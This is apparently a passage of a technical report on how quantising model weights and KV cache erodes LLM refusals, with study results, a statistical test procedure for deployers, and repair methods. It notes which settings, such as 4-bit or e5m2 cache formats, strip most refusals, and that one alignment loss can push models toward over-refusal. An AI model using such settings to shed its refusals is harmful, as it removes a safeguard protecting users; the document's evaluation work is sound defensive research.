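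A temperature that works for the original model may therefore not work for a low-bit copy. There is no simple correction, because the best temperature differed between models and quantisation methods. These results don't show what happens to refusals, although a model that repeats itself until it runs out of space may produce neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

### Rounding the KV cache

Precision and context length both affect rounding errors in the KV cache. Rounding the weights introduces one fixed set of errors that affects every prompt, whereas rounding the cache introduces new errors as the model processes text. These errors depend on the text, and there are more of them in a longer context.

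An error in a key changes how much attention a token gets. In the earlier example, a relevant token with a comparison score of 5 received 60% of the attention among 100 others with scores of 0. If rounding its key lowers the score to 4, its share falls to 35%. An error in a value changes only what the token contributes, and the effect is proportional to the token's share. This fits the results of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, where rounding the keys alone accounted for at least 76% of the damage to refusals in eight of the nine main models.

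That paper and *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by the same three researchers, both appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 and report the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence. Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. The main results on refusals come from the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, while 541 of the other prompts only test whether a model follows formatting instructions. The models answered with greedy decoding in up to 256 tokens, and WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion weights, labelled each reply as refusing or complying.

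The table shows the share of the 16-bit model's refusals that changed to compliance when the cache was rounded. The last column is the average of three sampled runs from a follow-up test.

| Model | Cache precision | T = 0 | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 bits | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | 87.2% |

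Refusals often drop abruptly as models are quantised to fewer bits. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits but 58.1% at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.8% at 3 bits.

Mistral-7B's loss of 15.2% is the most worrying of these results because its perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03, which an operator could easily overlook. Perplexity would have given a false alarm for Llama-3.1-8B, since it rose to 31 at 3 bits while the model kept nearly all its refusals. It would have been an adequate warning for Qwen2.5-7B, where it had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits.

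The 15.2% is a share of the requests that Mistral-7B initially refused, so the overall refusal rate fell by less. The published percentages fit 50 flips to compliance among 328 refusals, which means that the model initially refused about 63% of all requests. Fifty requests are 9.6% of the whole list, so the refusal rate fell by at most 9.6 percentage points. The drop may be smaller still, because the measure ignores requests that flipped from compliance to refusal. In Mixtral-8x7B at 4 bits, such flips fully offset the lost refusals.

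Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 90% is harder to interpret as a safety result, because much of the model's 4-bit text may have been useless. At 6 bits it already met the formatting instructions for only 16.8% of the prompts, down from 69.5%. Two annotators who counted gibberish as a refusal still found almost the same loss. But they labelled 200 replies across four models at two precisions each, and about 25 replies per case is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

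Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the channels, which are the individual positions in each list of key or value numbers. If all channels of a token share one set of levels, outliers make the steps coarser, as they do for weights, and a refusal signal carried by small values can round to zero. As this explanation predicts, giving each group of 64 channels its own levels cut Gemma-2-9B's loss at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. The same change left Qwen2.5-7B's loss at 88.2%, so coarse steps shared across many channels are not the only cause in that model.

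Most of these tests simulate the rounding, but the effect also appears in ordinary serving software. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. The model refused 99 of 100 requests with a 16-bit cache. It complied with 7 of those 99 when the cache used the e4m3 format and with 30 when it used e5m2, which stores each number with one fewer binary digit of precision. With evenly spaced 8-bit levels, the simulated loss was only 0.2%. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk to refusals.

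*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports no such loss for a newer model. The 16-bit version of Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, compared with 89.7% for a version with both weights and cache in 8-bit floating point. A version with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache reached 88.5%. The versions answered between 81.5% and 82.1% of harmless requests. These figures come from the developer's own test, but they show that rounding the weights and the cache together need not weaken refusals. They can't show whether the two errors interact, because no version rounded only the cache.

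### Does the loss grow with length or temperature?

Xu and colleagues measured the 15.2% loss on AdvBench requests, which are typically a single sentence, and gave the models no other text. They did not test long contexts, even though people quantise the cache mainly to save memory on long inputs.

A follow-up test put encyclopaedia passages of 512 to 8,192 tokens before 100 of the requests, with a new 16-bit comparison at each length. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost between 91% and 100% of its refusals at every length. Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, with no consistent trend across lengths. It had only about 65 refusals to lose at each length, so that range is roughly one to nine lost refusals.

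The test gave no sign that a longer context makes cache rounding more harmful, but it could easily have missed such an effect. Qwen2.5-7B had almost no refusals left to lose, and the counts for Mistral-7B were too small to reveal a moderate trend. At 8,192 tokens, the cache of a model like Llama-3.1-8B takes up only 1 GiB, so many users would have little reason to quantise it. Nobody seems to have tested refusals with a rounded cache at 100,000 tokens, where the memory savings matter and padding alone can change refusals. Some 4-bit builds lose much more accuracy on long inputs than on short ones, which suggests some caution here.

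The test at T = 0.6 seems to lack one of the four combinations needed to measure an interaction, the 16-bit cache at T = 0.6, because the percentages for Mistral-7B fit the same 328 greedy refusals in all three sampled runs. The sampled runs therefore include any flips that temperature would have caused by itself. Even so, Mistral-7B's average loss rose by only 0.3 points, and the largest rise in any of the four models was about the same. Since temperature alone can only add flips, this small rise means that sampling at 0.6 did not noticeably amplify the damage from cache rounding on this measure. However, the individual Mistral runs varied from 14.0% to 18.6%, so the average could hide an effect of a few points.

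### All three settings together

The cache experiments come closest to testing all three settings together, but they vary temperature and context length separately and include no 8,192-token inputs at T = 0.6. Roig's question-answering experiment included only one pair of models that differed in precision and measured fabrication instead of refusals.

The interaction between two settings may depend on the third, so testing each pair would not be enough. For example, the effects of a rounded cache and a higher temperature might add up on short requests but compound at 100,000 tokens if the longer input has already narrowed the refusal margins. The smallest complete test, with two values for each setting, needs eight combinations. Weights and cache would also have to be rounded separately, which would double that to sixteen.

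## How can a deployer check a configuration and protect its behaviour?

The most reliable check is to give the same prompts to the original model and the exact configuration users will get, then count the replies that change in each direction. Detecting a five-percentage-point change in the refusal rate takes roughly 300 to 600 prompts. Several methods can restore lost refusals, but they need extra memory or training, and their tests have important gaps. Switching to a build with more bits per weight is often simpler.

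### A test procedure

1. Run the same build, inference program, sampler, system prompt and reply limit that users will get. Two files labelled Q4_K_M can contain different numbers, and in Roig's data a two-month difference in the version of vLLM may have doubled one model's fabrication rate.
2. Test at the context lengths that users will reach, with documents or chats like theirs. GLM 4.6 did well at 128K tokens but invented answers to most trap questions at 200K.
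3. Give the same prompts to the original model. A refusal rate of 80% means little unless the original's rate is known. If the original is too large for the deployer's computer, renting a bigger one for a few hours is enough.
4. Include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and questions both with and without an answer in the supplied text. Otherwise a model that declines everything looks safe. Use every language that users write in. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, found that GPTQ raised Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe replies by about 3 percentage points in Korean and Arabic but by only 0.2 in English.
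5. At temperatures above 0, draw several replies to each prompt. In Larsen's data, three replies at T = 1 gave a more dependable label than one.
6. Put an 8-bit build through the same test. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed up to 10% of labels without a significant net shift, so some flips are normal.
7. Check a sample of the judge's labels by hand, without knowing which build wrote each reply. Include pairs in which the judge gave both replies the same label, because it may have made the same mistake twice.
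8. Decide before the test how large a loss would be unacceptable, and repeat the test after changing the file or the software.

Kadadekar's screen for changes in how refusals open can help to rank many builds but cannot replace this test.

### How many prompts?

When both configurations answer the same prompts, McNemar's test shows whether the flips lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. If b is the number of prompts that only the original refused, and c the number that only the new configuration refused, the test statistic is

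χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Prompts with the same label in both configurations drop out of the formula.

The number of prompts needed depends on the churn p and the net shift d that the deployer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level, it is approximately

n = (1.96·√p + 0.84·√(p − d²))² / d²

| Churn | Shift of 5 points | Shift of 3 points | Shift of 2 points |
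|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 18% | 560 | 1,570 | 3,530 |

Suppose 560 harmful requests produce 64 lost refusals and 36 new ones. Churn is then 18%, the net loss is 5 points, and χ² is 28² / 100 = 7.84, well above the threshold. If each build were tested on different prompts, detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 prompts per build.

The formula is unreliable when there are few flips. An exact version of the test treats each flip as a coin toss. If all the flips go in the same direction, it takes at least six to reach significance.

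A non-significant result does not prove that nothing changed. In the earlier example of 200 prompts, 12 refusals disappeared and 10 new ones appeared, a net loss of 1 percentage point. The margin of error is about 4.6 points, so the true loss could exceed 5 points. A deployer should consider this range as well as whether the test was significant.

Harmful requests, harmless requests and trap questions each need their own sample, so a full test with 560 of each takes 1,680 prompts. If the three tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 14%. A deployer can reduce this risk by setting a stricter threshold or repeating a surprising result with new prompts.

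McNemar's test no longer applies directly when each prompt has several replies. The deployer can instead calculate each prompt's refusal rate in both configurations, subtract one from the other, and average the differences across prompts. The margin of error for that average depends on how much the differences vary between prompts.

### Different replies at T = 0

In Larsen's experiment, some replies changed even under greedy decoding, partly because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the total. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

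Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's logits, and occasionally the reply, can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 replies to one prompt from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights at T = 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. After the team rewrote the main calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 replies from 26 to 42 seconds.

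Reproducible software removes one source of label flips from a comparison, but it does not widen decision margins. A deployer without such software can run the original configuration twice under realistic load and count the labels that change even though the settings did not.

### Gibberish needs its own label

Al Hakim and colleagues quantised Gemma-7B to 8 bits with SmoothQuant. The result was useless, probably because this type of model produces occasional very large signals between layers, which SmoothQuant also rounds. Three collections of harmful requests gave conflicting pictures of it:

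| Test | Original | SmoothQuant build |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, English: safe | 92.9% | 0% |
| MultiJail, English: unsafe | 6.9% | 0% |
| MultiJail, English: invalid | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Do-Not-Answer: harmful | 5.4% | 100% |
| HEx-PHI: harmful | 9.3% | 100% |

Only the MultiJail judge could label a reply as invalid, meaning unnatural or irrelevant. The other two tests gave the broken build the most dangerous score possible. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed this and left the build out of their later analysis.

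Quantisation can lower the rate of safe replies by making a model produce more invalid ones. When Llama-3.1-8B was quantised with GPTQ, safe replies to the Arabic requests fell from 31.9% to 15.3%, but unsafe replies also fell, from 21.4% to 15.2%, while invalid replies rose from 46.0% to 68.8%. The model had become worse at Arabic, not more willing to help with harmful requests. Reporting all three rates helps deployers avoid mistaking a loss of language ability for a loss of safety.

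### Keeping some weights at 16 bits

If a few weights matter most for refusals, leaving them unrounded should protect the model's behaviour. Al Hakim and colleagues call this critical weight protection. They run sample text through the model and measure each weight's sensitivity I, the average squared gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's error on that text. Each weight w then gets a safety score:

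score(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_general(w)

The first term comes from harmful requests and the second from ordinary instructions, and β, usually 1, balances the two. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest combined scores at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

| Model | Harmful replies (Do-Not-Answer): original | AWQ | Protected | Safe replies (MultiJail, Arabic): original | AWQ | Protected |
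|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

On Do-Not-Answer, only Gemma-7B had lost much safety with AWQ, and protection undid about half of that loss. Llama's 57-point gain in Arabic is hard to attribute to the method, and something else probably changed as well. Preserving weights should restore the original model's behaviour, not improve far beyond it. The original gave unsafe replies to only 21.4% of the Arabic requests, so at least 36 of the 57 points must come from requests that had received invalid replies.

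Protecting weights this way takes a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight, more than the 8.5 bits of Q8_0, and the file must also record which weights are stored at which precision. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits, about the same as Q6_K. At that setting, Llama's rate of harmful replies was 4.8%, still below the original's, but its accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions fell by 2.7 points. Kadadekar's Q6_K and Q8_0 builds changed judged refusals by less than 3 points without any special protection, so the relevant comparison is with an ordinary build of the same size.

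*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with another way of choosing the weights. At a temperature of 0.95, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 29.8% of requests at 16 bits, 37.1% with 4-bit AWQ and 30.6% with protection. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 9.4%, 15.2% and 9.8%. These results are easier to believe because the protected builds came within one percentage point of the original rates. But the method also selects 60% of the weights by default, so it may have the same memory problem.

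It is unclear how much the choice of weights matters. When Al Hakim and colleagues compared the two selection rules on Llama-3.1-8B, their own did better on HEx-PHI and the one from *Q-resafe* did better on Do-Not-Answer. Testing a build that keeps a random 60% of its weights at 16 bits would show whether either rule is better than choosing weights at random.

### Adding an alignment term

Most quantisation methods try only to reproduce the original's output. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to stay away from the base model, the version from before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse. Their method leaves the weights themselves alone and learns how to rescale and rotate them before rounding, so as to minimise

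L = KL(tuned, quantised) − α · KL(base, quantised)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of token probabilities is from the first. The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probabilities in the tuned model, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and base models. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

The table shows their SafetyBench scores with 4-bit weights and 4-bit signals between layers. OSTQuant is the method they built on.

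| Model | Base, 16-bit | Tuned, 16-bit | OSTQuant | With alignment term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The method adds little time. Quantising Llama-2-7B on one A100 graphics processor took 26 minutes instead of 22. But the method needs the base model, which some developers do not publish.

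The gains are weak evidence about refusals, because SafetyBench is the multiple-choice test on which Llama-3.1-8B scored just as well with its refusals removed. SafetyBench scores can also fall with little change in harmful replies. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, a GPTQ build of the same model dropped from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, while its harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer rose by only 0.6 points. Wee and colleagues tested refusals directly on Qwen2-7B, using AdvBench, and report that their build did best on that test too. They also chose α and the number of tokens partly by the SafetyBench score, so the 2.6-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B may be somewhat inflated.

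The formula could also make a model overcautious. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, and the base model refuses 30% of the time and the tuned model 90%. With α = 0.75, three possible quantised models would score as follows (lower is better):

| Quantised model refuses | Distance from tuned | Distance from base | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.037 | 0.583 | −0.400 |
| 90% (exact match) | 0 | 1.033 | −0.774 |
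| 97% | 0.053 | 1.853 | −1.337 |

The formula scores a model higher if it refuses more often than the tuned model than if it matches the tuned model exactly. In practice, the method can only rescale and rotate frozen weights, which limits how far it can overshoot. Anyone who uses it should still take particular care to test whether the model refuses harmless requests.

### Patching with further training

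*Q-resafe* can also repair a model after quantisation. For each prompt, it takes the original model's reply as the good example and the quantised model's reply as the bad one. It then trains the quantised model to favour the good replies, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. To save time and limit side effects, it updates only the weights that matter most for safety, judged by the magnitude of weight times gradient, and rounds the updates to the quantised model's precision.

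Chen and colleagues tested how many weights need updating in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation out of ten.

| Weights updated | Harmful replies | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

This is a large improvement for about an hour of computing. The 42.2% is the unpatched model's rate, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to cite it as proof that identifying the critical weights is essential. Updating every weight gave the lowest rate, so selecting weights saves time but does not improve safety.

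Rounding may not have caused most of the damage. The 42.2% almost matches the paper's 42.3% for a build made with QLoRA, which involves further training. The 8-bit QLoRA build was nearly as bad, at 41.7%, which suggests that the training was responsible rather than the number of bits. The patched model's MT-Bench score also rose above the 16-bit original's 6.65, so the patch did more than restore the original. The main results include no test of over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

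*Q-realign* aims to restore refusals lost in earlier fine-tuning while the model is being quantised. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) observed that harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different internal activity in the original model, and that fine-tuning blurs the difference. For each layer, they train a simple classifier on the original model to tell the two apart. During quantisation, the software learns scaling and clipping values that keep the activity for harmless requests close to its previous values and push the activity for harmful ones to the harmful side of the classifier.

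The tests used 8-bit builds of three models fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Accuracy is the score on a general-knowledge exam.

| Model | Harmful score before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3% | 72.8% |

The repair needed 7 GB of memory for the Llama model and took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The main comparison does not include an ordinary 8-bit build of the same fine-tuned models, so it does not show how much rounding alone would have changed the scores. It also does not measure over-refusal. The method suits someone whose model lost refusals during fine-tuning, but there is no evidence yet that it repairs a 4-bit build in which rounding has weakened refusals.

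It makes sense for deployers who find a problem to try another build before any of these repairs. If the only problem is lost refusals at a high temperature, they can use Howard and colleagues' refusal-gated decoding, which doesn't change the weights.

### Models released at 4 bits

Some developers use quantisation-aware training, which prepares a model to work with rounded weights from the start. The model computes its output with rounded weights, while the software applies each correction to a more precise copy of the weights. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work after rounding.

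Quantisation-aware training can itself make a model produce more harmful replies. Chen and colleagues applied one such method, LLM-QAT, to Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmless training text. Harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. A developer who does the safety training and testing on the rounded weights may avoid this increase, but someone who adds quantisation-aware training to a finished model has to check for it.

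OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) store most of their weights in 4 bits, the first in the MXFP4 format and the second as integers. Both developers accounted for the rounding during the later stages of training, and neither published a 16-bit version. Converting the 4-bit release to 16 bits keeps the same rounded values, so comparing the two would not show how rounding affected refusals. That would require a comparison with an unrounded version, which only the developer could make.

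A deployer can still compare a new build with the released model. Converting gpt-oss-120b from MXFP4 to another 4-bit format rounds its weights a second time, to levels not used in training, so the conversion needs the same test as any other quantisation.

Google published Gemma 3 both as ordinary 16-bit weights and in versions with quantisation-aware training, which allows a fuller comparison. Comparing only those two would mix the effect of the extra training with that of rounding. Adding a third build, the ordinary model rounded to the same 4-bit format, would show whether the extra training preserves refusals better than rounding alone.
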